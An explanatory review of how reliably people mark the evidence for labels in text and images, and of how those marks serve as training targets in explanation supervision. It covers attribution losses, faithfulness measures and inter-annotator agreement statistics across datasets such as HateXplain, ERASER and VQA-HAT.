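# How reliable human judgments of relevant evidence are as training targets for models

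## What is a human evidence judgment, and how is a model trained on it?

A human evidence judgment is a person's decision about which parts of a text or an image justify an answer. A reader who labels a film review as negative can also highlight the sentence that led them to that label, and a radiologist who reports a tumour can outline it. Researchers train models on these judgments together with the ordinary labels. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) introduced the practice for text. Annotators highlighted evidence for each label so that a classifier could learn more from each example and need fewer examples.

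A later motive for collecting evidence judgments, now at least as important, is to keep models from relying on shortcuts. A model that learns from labels alone can use anything that predicts them, including a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, demonstrated this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in one corner of every image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small neural network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, against 96% on test images without the squares. The problem appears in accuracy on data drawn differently from the training data (out-of-distribution accuracy), but not in accuracy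 on data drawn like the training data (in-distribution accuracy), because there the squares still indicate the digit. A person asked for the evidence would have marked the strokes of the digit and not the corner, which is information that the labels lack.

### Kinds of evidence mark

An evidence mark is any human record of which parts of an input bear on an answer. For text, the mark is a rationale, which is the words or sentences that a person highlights to justify a label. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected rationales for natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the second is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and the evidence for it is "holds a stick"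 and "empty-handed", while the colour of the clothes is irrelevant.

The annotators for e-SNLI saw the label first, then highlighted the words they considered essential and wrote a short explanation using those words. The interface required at least one highlighted word in each sentence for a contradiction and at least one in the first sentence for an entailment. For a neutral pair, it allowed highlighting only in the second sentence. Some of the regularity in these rationales therefore comes from these rules rather than from how annotators read the sentences.

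Rationales tend to cover only a small part of the text. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that 18% of the words in e-SNLI are highlighted. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers highlight the parts of a social-media post that justified calling it hateful or offensive. The workers marked about 5.5 tokens (roughly, words) per post, while posts in the collection average 23.4 tokens. The procedure has changed little since. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech collection, three annotators labeled every token in each post 1 or 0.

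For images, the usual counterpart is a human attention map, which gives each region a weight. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people a blurred picture with a question about it and let them sharpen the parts that would help to answer it by rubbing with the mouse. The resulting map depends on the question as well as the picture. For one picture, people sharpened the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the player and the racket when asked "Which game is being played?"

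*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) collected human evidence judgments through an online game called ClickMe. A player sees a sharp photograph with the name of the object above it and paints over the most informative parts. A neural network receives only the painted parts, with each dab of the brush widened to roughly double its size. The round ends when the network correctly identifies the object or after seven seconds, and the player earns more points for a faster identification. The game yielded 472,946 maps on 196,499 images, or about 2.4 maps per image. Scoring players by the network's success keeps them from painting at random, but they could learn to mark what the network responds to instead of what they themselves find informative. Linsley and colleagues judged this unlikely, partly because the maps correlate strongly with those from an earlier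 version of the game that paired two humans.

Eye tracking uses a camera to record where people look, so it captures their behaviour without asking them to decide what counts as evidence. It is expensive to collect at scale, so several groups have used the mouse as a substitute. People also look at different things in a picture when they are trying to answer a question about it than when they are looking freely.

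Finally, experts draw outlines or boxes, which are turned into a mask, a yes-or-no label for each pixel. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) uses medical images on which an expert has drawn the region that holds the relevant information. Because a mask has no gradations, a pixel just inside the line counts as fully relevant and its neighbour just outside counts as irrelevant.

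### From marks to a training target

To train a model on the words people highlight as evidence, researchers must convert the highlights to numbers. With one annotator this is simple. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes the conversion for e-SNLI, where a highlighted word becomes 1 and any other word becomes 0. With several annotators, researchers must also choose how to combine the marks. Mathew and colleagues averaged the two or three sets of marks on each post and passed the average through a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

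Suppose that two annotators each mark four words in a 20-word text, and two of those words are the same. Averaging their marks gives 1 for each of the two shared words, 0.5 for each of the four words that only one annotator marked, and 0 for each of the other 14. A plain softmax turns these values into shares of about 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 per word, which barely separates marked words from unmarked ones. Mathew and colleagues therefore tuned a temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.2, for example, the shares become 0.41, 0.03 and 0.003. Lowering the temperature sharpens the target, but it also makes a single annotator's judgment count for less, so that a word only one of them marked now gets less than a tenth of the weight of a shared word.

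For images, the weights have to match the units the model works with. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a model that receives a list of candidate regions, each a box around an object. They scored each box by dividing the average human attention inside it by the sum of the averages inside and outside. A box that received the same average attention as the rest of the image scores 0.5.

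Explanation supervision is the general name for training that uses evidence marks in addition to labels. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give its classical form:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

A loss is a quantity that training tries to minimize. The task loss grows when the model's answers are wrong or uncertain, the explanation loss grows as its explanation departs from the human marks, and λ (lambda) sets their relative weight. When λ multiplies the explanation loss, a value of 0 means the marks have no effect, while a very large value means the model can lower its total loss by fitting the marks even as its answers get worse. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the two terms similar in size, which was 1,000 in most of their experiments. Selvaraju and colleagues instead multiplied the task loss by λ, using a value of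 10 for question answering, so a larger λ gives the marks less weight. Values of λ from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

### Attribution losses

An attribution is a score for each part of an input, computed from the model and meant to show how much that part affected the output. An attribution loss penalises the model when its attributions differ from the evidence marks. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one pixel or word score changes slightly.

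Ross and colleagues penalise input gradients in places that should not matter. Their annotation A runs opposite to a highlight, with 1 for each feature that ought to be irrelevant and 0 for everything else. For each training example the model first computes its probabilities p for all classes k. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, then gives the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to every input feature d. The penalty keeps only the gradients where A is 1, squares them and adds them up:

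penalty = Σ over d of ( A_d × ∂/∂x_d [ Σ over k of log p_k ] )²

The total loss includes this penalty and the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, so the next update changes the network's weights to give the forbidden features less influence. In the digit example, A would be 1 on the corners.

The penalty shrinks gradients outside the evidence instead of enlarging them inside it because nobody knows in advance how large a proper gradient should be, whereas "close to zero" is a clear target. A model that is confidently right can have small gradients everywhere, even on the features that made it confident. Ross and colleagues also chose a soft penalty over deleting the features outright because human annotations may be imprecise. If A is 1 everywhere, the penalty contains no human information, but it still smooths the model's response to its inputs. That smoothing can improve generalisation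 by itself, which matters for every experiment of this type.

Direct alignment instead compares the whole attribution with the whole evidence mark. Human weights run from 0 to 1 while gradients have no upper limit, so Selvaraju and colleagues compare rankings. For each pair of regions that the model ranks differently from the human map, their loss adds the difference between the model's two scores. Suppose the human map ranks the racket first, the player second and the fence third, while the model's scores are 0.3 for the racket, 0.8 for the player and 0.5 for the fence. The model ranks the racket below the player, which adds 0.5, and below the fence, which adds 0.2. The player and fence are in the right order and add nothing, so the loss is 0.7. The scores are always for the correct answer, even when the model would have given another, because people have marked no evidence for wrong answers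 and it is hard to say what such evidence would be.

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely the proportions of two lists of numbers match, regardless of the numbers' overall size. If a person marked the racket and the player but not the fence, and the model scored them 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the lists are (1, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0.8, 0.5), and their cosine similarity is 0.79. Doubling all the model's scores would not change it. Because training minimizes the loss but should raise the similarity, the loss uses either one minus the cosine or the negative cosine.

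Some researchers align attention weights instead of gradients. Attention is a component of many networks that assigns a weight to each word or region before later layers compute the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues object that the later layers may not use the attention component's output, so a model can attend to the right region and still give its habitual answer. This is less likely when gradients are aligned, because they are computed through the whole network, from input region to answer.

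### Mark-based augmentation

The other family of methods, mark-based augmentation, uses the marks to edit the training inputs and leaves the model's explanations alone. Ying and colleagues describe two such edits. The first, which they call sufficiency, hides everything that people left unmarked, and the model must still give the correct answer. The second, which they call uncertainty, hides the marked parts, and the loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform. With four possible answers and all the evidence hidden, each answer should get 25%.

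When part of an input is hidden, the network still needs some value in its place. After comparing several options, Ying and colleagues replaced each hidden region's features with a row of minus ones. Viviano and colleagues shuffled the pixels outside the expert's mask, differently each time the image was presented. Shuffling destroys the spatial pattern but keeps the overall brightness, and because the result differs every time, the network cannot learn to rely on the edit itself.

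An attribution loss scores the model's explanation, and the model may lower that loss in ways nobody intended. Augmentation instead changes the information available to the model, so a network trained on images without the grey square in the corner cannot learn the rule about it. But augmentation requires evidence that a program can cut out. One of the shortcuts that Dembinsky and colleagues tested was a colour cast over the whole picture, which a mask cannot separate from the object because it covers the object as well as the background.

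### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how closely a model's explanation matches human evidence marks. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation shows what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to keep these criteria apart, because an explanation can look right to people and still misdescribe the model. The distinction is especially important for alignment losses, which optimise plausibility directly. If a model trained on human marks produces explanations that resemble them, this does not show that its answers depend on the parts people marked.

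Researchers test faithfulness by deletion. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text collections with rationales, define two measures, both of which start from the probability that the model gives its own prediction on the full text:

comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability with the explanation's words removed

sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability on the explanation's words alone

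A model might give "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 and offer six words as its explanation. If removing those words lowers the probability to 0.35, the explanation's comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.55. If keeping only those words lowers it to 0.85, the sufficiency is the drop of 0.05. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

In practice, the more plausible of two explanations can be the less faithful one. DeYoung and colleagues explained the predictions of one model of film reviews in several ways. Attention weights matched the human rationales better than the scores from LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. On a scale from 0 to 1 for recovering the marked words, attention scored 0.42 and LIME 0.28. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.19 to attention's 0.13. Comprehensiveness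 is a rough measure because it relies on deleting words, which leaves text unlike anything in the training data. Even deleting randomly chosen words gave a score of 0.06 for the same model. DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### Measures of agreement

Measuring how far people agree about evidence requires comparing what each of them marked. The 20-word text above, in which the annotators each marked four words and had two in common, shows how much the result depends on the measure used.

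Raw agreement is the share of words that both annotators treated the same way. They marked the same two words and left the same 14 unmarked, so they agree on 16 of 20, or 0.80. Most of that agreement comes from words that neither marked. If they had marked no words in common, raw agreement would still be 0.60.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

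Each annotator marks a fifth of the words. If they did so at random, both would mark a given word with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would skip it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance agreement is 0.68. With an observed agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and values below 0 mean agreement worse than chance.

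Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Here the annotators differ on 4 of 20 words, so observed disagreement is 0.20. Pooling all 40 decisions, of which 8 are marks, gives an expected disagreement of 0.328, so alpha is 0.39. Its advantage is that it also handles more than two annotators and graded scores. Kappa and alpha both measure chance-corrected agreement, meaning agreement beyond what random marking would give.

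Intersection over union divides the number of words that both annotators marked by the number that at least one of them marked, which here gives 2 / 6 = 0.33. Words that nobody marked don't affect the result. For masks, the same calculation uses pixels.

If the text grows to 100 words and the marks stay as they are, the measures move apart:

| Measure | 20 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.96 |
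| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.48 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Intersection over union | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The annotators' overlap is the same across the columns. Kappa rises because two people who each pick four words out of 100 are less likely to pick the same ones by chance. Intersection over union doesn't change, but it isn't corrected for chance, so it tends to be high when annotators mark much of the text. Two annotators who each mark 16 of 20 words at random would typically score about 0.67.

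Rank correlation is suited to comparing attention maps with graded weights. Das and colleagues shrink two maps to a 14 by 14 grid, rank the cells of each map by weight, and correlate the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1. Because the method compares only ranks, a map with one sharp peak and a map with a broad hill can still agree fully if they rank the cells in the same order. The disadvantage is that the ranking of all the nearly irrelevant cells counts as much as the ranking of the few that matter.

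### Reliability, validity and usefulness

Evidence marks must pass three separate tests to make a good training target. One is reliability, which means that other people, or the same people on another day, would put the marks in the same places. If they would not, the model learns the quirks of the particular annotators. Reliability also depends on how annotators are instructed. The annotators for *X-MuTeST* started with detailed guidelines but still agreed too little, so the organisers held more guidance sessions and had them mark the posts again, after which agreement rose. Such a rise can mean that annotators see the evidence more clearly, or that they have learned a convention.

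Marks are valid if they pick out evidence that bears on the label. Agreement between annotators cannot establish this, because people can share a mistake. A more direct check is to show the marked parts to new observers. Linsley and colleagues flashed pictures at 120 people, who had about half a second to say whether they saw an animal. One group saw the parts that ClickMe players had painted, and their accuracy reached its ceiling when 6% of the pixels were visible. The other group saw the parts that attract the eye in free viewing, and needed the whole picture to reach theirs. The painted parts were therefore enough for recognition, but that does not make them complete. DeYoung and colleagues likewise note that rationales should suffice for a judgment but may leave out other evidence. Such omissions are a serious problem if the loss penalises everything outside the marks, because it then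 trains the model away from real evidence that nobody highlighted.

Human evidence marks are useful if a model trained with them answers new inputs more accurately than a model trained on the labels alone, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Comparing only these two models can mislead, because an attribution penalty can help by smoothing the model, wherever the marks lie, as the case with A equal to 1 everywhere shows. A random-mark control checks for this by repeating the training with random marks in place of the human ones. If the gain is just as large, the information in the human marks did not cause it.

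## How much do people agree about which words are evidence?

Published figures for chance-corrected agreement on rationales range from 0.36 to about 0.85. Some of that spread is due to task difficulty, but much of it comes from who marked the rationales, what instructions they had and how researchers calculated agreement.

### Hate speech

Mathew and colleagues' HateXplain dataset has 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from the social network Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority label was hateful or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted the words that could justify it. Mathew and colleagues tried to assign the highlighting to workers who had labelled the post, but couldn't always do so, so some workers explained a label that somebody else had chosen.

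*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for these rationales and 0.42 for the labels. The difference doesn't show that people agree more about the evidence than about the answer, because workers highlighted words only in posts that a majority had already judged hateful or offensive, which leaves out many of the doubtful ones. Mathew and colleagues also found their posts by searching for words on lists of offensive terms. The three most common content words in the hate-speech rationales appear in 30% of the hateful posts. People can easily agree that a slur is evidence, so agreement would probably be lower on hateful posts without one.

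Another figure reported for HateXplain, 0.46, almost certainly measures agreement on labels. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) cites it as agreement on rationales and credits the original paper. But Mathew and colleagues give the figure right after they describe the majority vote on labels, and they compare it with earlier hate-speech datasets, at least one of which has no rationales.

The arithmetic supports this reading. Mathew and colleagues left 919 posts (4.6%) out of their analysis because the three workers each chose a different label. With three classes of roughly equal size, expected disagreement is about 0.66, so an alpha of 0.42 implies observed disagreement of about 0.38. Without the 919 posts, observed disagreement falls to 0.35 and alpha rises to 0.46. The two label figures are therefore consistent, and 0.49 is the figure to use for rationales.

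Muscato and colleagues also report agreement for HateBRXplain, a dataset of about 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians. Two experts decided whether each comment was offensive and marked the words that showed it. Alpha is 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the rationales. Both are higher than for HateXplain, but the annotators were experts and had only two labels to choose from, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the higher agreement.

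*X-MuTeST* reports the highest agreement for hate speech. Three annotators per language marked posts in Telugu, Hindi and English that already had labels. Agreement was 61 to 80% in the first rounds. After more guidance and a second round, the overall kappa was 0.81 for Telugu, 0.83 for Hindi and 0.85 for English. There are two reasons to trust these values somewhat less. First, every word in a post labeled "not hateful" gets a 0 by rule, and such posts make up 66% of the Hindi collection. If the calculation included them, it counted many words on which nobody could disagree, which raises kappa just as lengthening a text does. Second, the overall Telugu kappa is lower than every pairwise kappa (0.83 to 0.88), which is hard to explain if they all come from the same marks.

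### Agreement across tasks

DeYoung and colleagues report how much annotators agreed for six of the seven collections in ERASER. For the seventh, doctors marked evidence in articles about clinical trials. DeYoung and colleagues expected the doctors to agree because of their expertise, but did not test this by having several doctors mark the same articles. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle add new rationales for checking claims about climate change, and cite agreement for RaFoLa, a collection of news articles in which annotators looked for signs of forced labour.

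| Collection and task | Annotators | Instructions | Agreement on rationales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, hate speech | 2–3 crowd workers per post | Highlight words that justify the majority label | alpha 0.49 | Muscato and colleagues |
| HateBRXplain, offensive comments | 2 experts | Mark words that support the label | alpha 0.62 | Muscato and colleagues |
| X-MuTeST, hate speech | 3 per language | Mark hateful words in labelled posts, then repeat after guidance | kappa 0.81–0.85 | *X-MuTeST* |
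| Climate-Fever, claim checking | 3, with personal instruction | Mark words that support or contradict a claim | kappa 0.36 | Brandl and Eberle |
| RaFoLa, forced labour in the news | 2, on 100 articles | Mark passages that justify each label | intersection over union 0.73 | Brandl and Eberle |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions on Wikipedia | 3 crowd workers, 199 documents | Mark all the evidence | kappa with majority 0.62 | DeYoung and colleagues |
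| Movie Reviews, sentiment | 2, on 96 documents | Mark all the evidence | kappa with majority 0.71 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| e-SNLI, inference | 3, on 9,807 pairs | Highlight words essential to a given label | kappa with majority 0.74 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | Researchers, 99 documents | Mark evidence for comparison with existing marks | kappa 0.73 | DeYoung and colleagues |
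| CoS-E, common-sense questions | Researchers, 100 questions | Mark evidence for comparison with existing marks | kappa 0.62 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| FEVER, fact checking | Researchers, 24 documents | Mark evidence for comparison with existing marks | kappa 0.85 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| SST-2, sentiment | 2, on 195 sentences | Verify a language model's highlights | alpha 0.84 | Mihaila |
| CoLA, grammar | 2, on 51 sentences | Verify a language model's highlights | alpha 0.64 | Mihaila |

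The 0.84 for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, isn't comparable with the figures for people who started from a blank text, because the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the rationales and two people then verified them. Two verifiers who accepted every highlight without reading it would reach an alpha of 1. When Mihaila compared the model's highlights with unaided human marks during development, people had marked only 58% of the words that the model highlighted. Mihaila attributes the gap between SST-2 and HateXplain to words like "excellent" and "terrible", which make sentiment easier to locate. That may be true, but the comparison is between two people checking a draft and three people choosing a label.

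ERASER's figures have a different problem. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that includes that annotator's own vote. Suppose that three people each mark 20% of the words at random. Any two of them have a kappa of 0, but each has a kappa of 0.39 with the majority, because each person's own vote helps decide it. Annotators on e-SNLI highlight about 18% of the words, so their 0.74 should be compared with a chance score of nearly 0.4 rather than 0.

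Movie Reviews had only two annotators. On average, they recovered 99% of the "majority" words, which suggests that the majority was the set of words both had marked. If so, the reported precision of 0.69 means that one annotator left out about three in ten of the words the other marked, even though both had to mark all the evidence.

For the other three ERASER collections, members of the research team marked the evidence in a sample and compared their marks with the existing rationales. The highest kappa, 0.85 for FEVER, comes from 24 documents. Most ERASER collections also use whole sentences as evidence, so annotators can't disagree about where a phrase begins and ends. In CoS-E, where annotators highlight words inside a short question, kappa was 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

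RaFoLa shows that people can agree about evidence in long texts. Its articles average 945 tokens, and its annotators reached an intersection over union of 0.73, which means that two annotators who mark equal amounts share about 84% of their marks. Little of that overlap would arise by chance if the marks cover a small part of the article.

Climate-Fever has the lowest agreement in the table, with a kappa of 0.36. Brandl and Eberle used two students and one of the researchers as annotators, after trying to recruit crowd workers, who had trouble with the set-up. Each claim came with five statements retrieved automatically from Wikipedia, and annotators marked the words that supported the claim and the words that contradicted it. One claim was "The polar bear population has been growing", which gives neither a period nor a place. Some of the retrieved statements cover particular years, and one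 mentions bears without saying that they are polar bears. Annotators had to decide whether such a statement was relevant to the claim before they could mark any words in it. The kappa also counts disagreement about whether a word supports or contradicts the claim, even when annotators agree that the word is evidence.

### Differences between demographic groups

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, tested whether disagreement about evidence is related to annotators' age and ethnicity. They used 480 sentences from DynaSent (a collection of customer reviews), 263 sentences from SST-2 and 500 questions from CoS-E. They recruited six groups of annotators, made up of Black, Latino and White people either under 36 or over 37. Each item received one annotation from each group, and each person annotated about ten items. After exclusions, the dataset contained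 7,458 annotations from 744 people.

Many datasets give annotators a label and ask for evidence. Jakobsen and colleagues instead let people choose their own answer first, because explaining someone else's choice is error-prone. People who choose different answers will naturally cite different words, so the team analyzed rationales only for items on which all six people gave the same answer. That left 209 of the 480 DynaSent sentences, 152 of the 263 from SST-2 and 161 of the 500 CoS-E questions.

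People still marked different words on these items. One CoS-E question is "Where would you find people standing in a line outside?" Jakobsen and colleagues point out that people can agree on "bus depot" and justify it with "people standing", with "a line outside", or with both. Agreement, measured by F1, was lowest on CoS-E and highest on DynaSent. For two people, F1 is twice the number of words they both marked, divided by the number one marked plus the number the other marked. White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to other people's. Young Black annotators' rationales were the least similar on the two sentiment collections.

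Some of this could come from how much people marked. On SST-2, young Black annotators marked 25% of the words, less than any other group, and marking fewer words than someone else lowers F1 even when the other person marked all of those words too. But on DynaSent they marked slightly more than average and still agreed less with others, so length is only part of the explanation. Each group also had only 26 to 50 people in each collection, so a few unusual annotators could shift its average. The groups differed in gender balance too, with women making up 67% of the young Black annotators on DynaSent and 40% of the young Latino ones.

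Jakobsen and colleagues then compared each group's rationales with those of 16 language models they had trained on the same tasks, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa. They scored the input words with two methods: attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output score back to the input words. They took the highest-scoring words as the model's rationale, with the number set by how much the group usually marked. They conclude that models match older and White annotators best. On both sentiment collections, older annotators of each ethnicity matched the models better than younger ones, except on SST-2, where young White annotators matched them better than older White annotators. There were no large differences on CoS-E.

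The lengths of the rationales offer a simpler explanation for this result. If a person marks 30% of the words and a program picks 30% at random, about 30% of the picks will be right and about 30% of the person's words will be found, for an F1 of about 0.30. The F1 expected from random picks is thus about equal to the share of words marked, and groups that mark more get a higher score from a model that has learned nothing about evidence. Jakobsen and colleagues give the share for each group:

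| Share of words marked | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent, older | 33.7% | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| DynaSent, younger | 32.5% | 29.8% | 29.1% |
| SST-2, older | 32.1% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| SST-2, younger | 25.1% | 27.8% | 32.7% |
| CoS-E, older | 31.9% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| CoS-E, younger | 32.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |

On the sentiment collections, older annotators marked more words than younger ones, and the models matched them better, in every comparison except among White annotators on SST-2. The sizes of the differences also suggest that the amount marked could explain the match. The groups that marked the most and the least differed by an average of 5 percentage points over the three collections, and the average gap in F1 between the best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054. The models' average F1 was 0.29, roughly what random picks would score. There could still be a real demographic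 bias, but showing one would require a comparison with random marks of each group's usual length.

In most of the comparisons, larger models matched human rationales less well than smaller ones, and the gap between groups was unrelated to model size. Newer models do better when they name the evidence themselves. Brandl and Eberle asked Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral to list the words that showed the sentiment of the same SST-2 sentences. Kappa with the combined human rationales was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, well above chance. Because the comparison pools the annotators, it does not show whose rationales these models match best.

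### Why people disagree

Carelessness surely causes some of the disagreement, but it probably does not explain the lowest figures. The Climate-Fever annotators were a small group who were instructed in person and included a member of the research team, yet their agreement was only 0.36. Crowd workers can be less careful, but when Jakobsen and colleagues excluded 185 of their 929 annotators, it was mostly for mismatched answers about ethnicity. Only a few failed the attention check or gave the wrong age.

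The direct way to measure carelessness is to have the same person mark the same text twice. This distinguishes people who mark at random from people who follow a stable personal standard, who will repeat their own marks even if nobody else shares them. Brandl and Eberle did this with three claims, containing 15 statements in total, which each annotator saw in a trial batch and again several weeks later. This sample is too small to show whether people repeat their marks. The annotators were also new to the task in the trial batch, so a change could reflect learning as easily as inconsistency.

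Vague instructions have clearer effects. The 61 to 80% agreement in *X-MuTeST* is described as "moderate to substantial", which suggests that the figures are kappa values. If so, agreement rose from between 0.61 and 0.80 at first to between 0.81 and 0.85 at the end. Guidance may therefore have removed more than half of the disagreement in the worst rounds and little in the best. This is an upper estimate, because annotators would also correct slips when they looked at the same posts again, and no group marked them again without the extra guidance.

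Experts also need guidance on what counts as evidence. For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), four legal experts prepared guidelines for judging evidence in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They labelled three decisions independently, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines. Among other things, they had to define more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion. Their legal knowledge was not enough to settle that question, and they found little help in the existing literature.

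The wording of an instruction can also change which words count as evidence. For the sentiment sentences, Jakobsen and colleagues asked people to mark all the words that showed evidence for their answer. For CoS-E, they asked people to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence. If a review calls a film "dull, slow and pointless", the first instruction covers all three adjectives. A strict annotator following the second might mark none of them, because removing any one leaves two others that still make the verdict obvious.

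That example suggests that annotators disagree partly because a text often contains several sets of words that would each justify the answer. Neither care nor better wording can fully remove this cause. Muscato and colleagues describe a one-line joke from HateXplain in which three annotators highlighted different words. The joke has an ethnic slur in the question and a punch line that links Muslims with terrorism, and either would be enough to call it hateful.

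This kind of redundancy can greatly lower agreement. Suppose a 20-sentence review has four equally damning sentences, and two careful readers each mark two of them, which is enough to justify the label. If they choose among the four at random, they will share one sentence on average, for a kappa of about 0.44. That is close to the 0.49 for HateXplain, though neither reader has made a mistake. Asking readers to mark all the evidence should help, since both would then mark all four sentences. It helps less when the evidence varies in strength and each reader has to decide where to stop, as the two annotators of Movie Reviews did.

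People can agree on an answer without agreeing on the evidence for it, and vice versa. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two legal experts predicted the outcomes of human-rights cases and marked the facts behind their predictions. In one of the cases chosen for closer study, they predicted the same outcome but agreed less about the rationale. In another, they agreed closely on the rationale but predicted different outcomes, having found the same facts relevant and weighed them differently. A model trained to match their marks would learn which facts the experts found relevant, but not how to weigh them.

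None of these studies measures how much of the disagreement each cause produces. Agreement statistics alone can't show this, because they count a different piece of good evidence the same way as a mistake. A second reader can distinguish the two. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, one expert extracts passages from the facts of a case, and under the guidelines another expert judges whether a set of highlighted passages supports the outcome and is sufficient to reach it. If readers accept each other's marks as sufficient despite low overlap, the text has several good rationales, but if they reject them, at least one annotator has made an error or understood the task differently.

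## How much do people agree about which parts of an image are evidence?

When people answer questions about pictures, the mean rank correlation between different people's attention maps is about 0.62 if they sharpen a blurred image with the mouse, and about 0.77 if a camera tracks their eyes. Neither figure corrects for people's tendency to look at the middle of a picture whatever the question, so two maps can match even if they contain little information about the evidence. Agreement among experts varies with what they are looking for. Radiologists who outline findings on chest X-rays mostly agree about an enlarged heart but often disagree about hazier findings.

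### Sharpening a blurred picture

Das and colleagues' maps form a dataset called VQA-HAT (Visual Question Answering, Human Attention). About 800 crowd workers made maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions. Each rub sharpened a region further, so the maps have gradations. To measure agreement, Das and colleagues collected three maps for each validation question. The mean rank correlation between different people's maps was 0.623.

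They then compared the human maps with maps from two kinds of model. The first was a saliency model, trained to predict where people look when they view a picture for three seconds without a task. The second kind comprised two networks that use attention weights to answer questions about images. The saliency model matched the human maps better than either network, with a correlation of 0.497, even though it never receives the question. The better of the two networks, the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, led the main competition for the task in 2016 but had a correlation of only 0.264.

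A score of 0.623 is hard to interpret because two people who agreed perfectly could score well below 1. Each map has 196 cells, and a worker who sharpens only a small region leaves most of them with the same weight. Das and colleagues broke such ties by adding tiny random numbers. If two workers sharpen the same 39 cells with exactly the same emphasis, the other 157 cells end up in a random order in each map, and the expected correlation is only about 0.49. If they sharpened the same half of the picture in this way, it would be about 0.88. The score therefore depends on how much of the picture people sharpen as well as where, so 0.623 may understate their agreement about the evidence.

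### Centre bias

Maps of where people look tend to have more weight in the middle, a pattern called centre bias. Das and colleagues suggest that it appears in VQA-HAT partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, so they often asked about a prominent object near the centre. To measure the bias, Das and colleagues made an artificial map with its weight in the middle. Its mean correlation was 0.458 with the human maps and 0.877 with the saliency model's maps.

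These numbers give a rough idea of how much agreement the centre can explain. If two maps agree only because both favour the centre, their correlation should be about the product of their correlations with the central map. For two people, that is 0.458 × 0.458, or 0.21, which is far below the observed 0.623. For a person and the saliency model, it is 0.458 × 0.877, or 0.40, which is most of the observed 0.497. The estimate is crude because it multiplies averages over many pictures, but it still suggests that people agree about much more than the centre, while the saliency model's agreement with people comes mostly from the centre.

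Das and colleagues also checked for centre bias by removing every human map that correlated positively with the central map and repeating the comparison on the rest.

| Compared with human maps | All maps | Centre-biased maps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, phrase level | 0.256 | 0.048 |
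| Hierarchical Co-Attention, word level | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |

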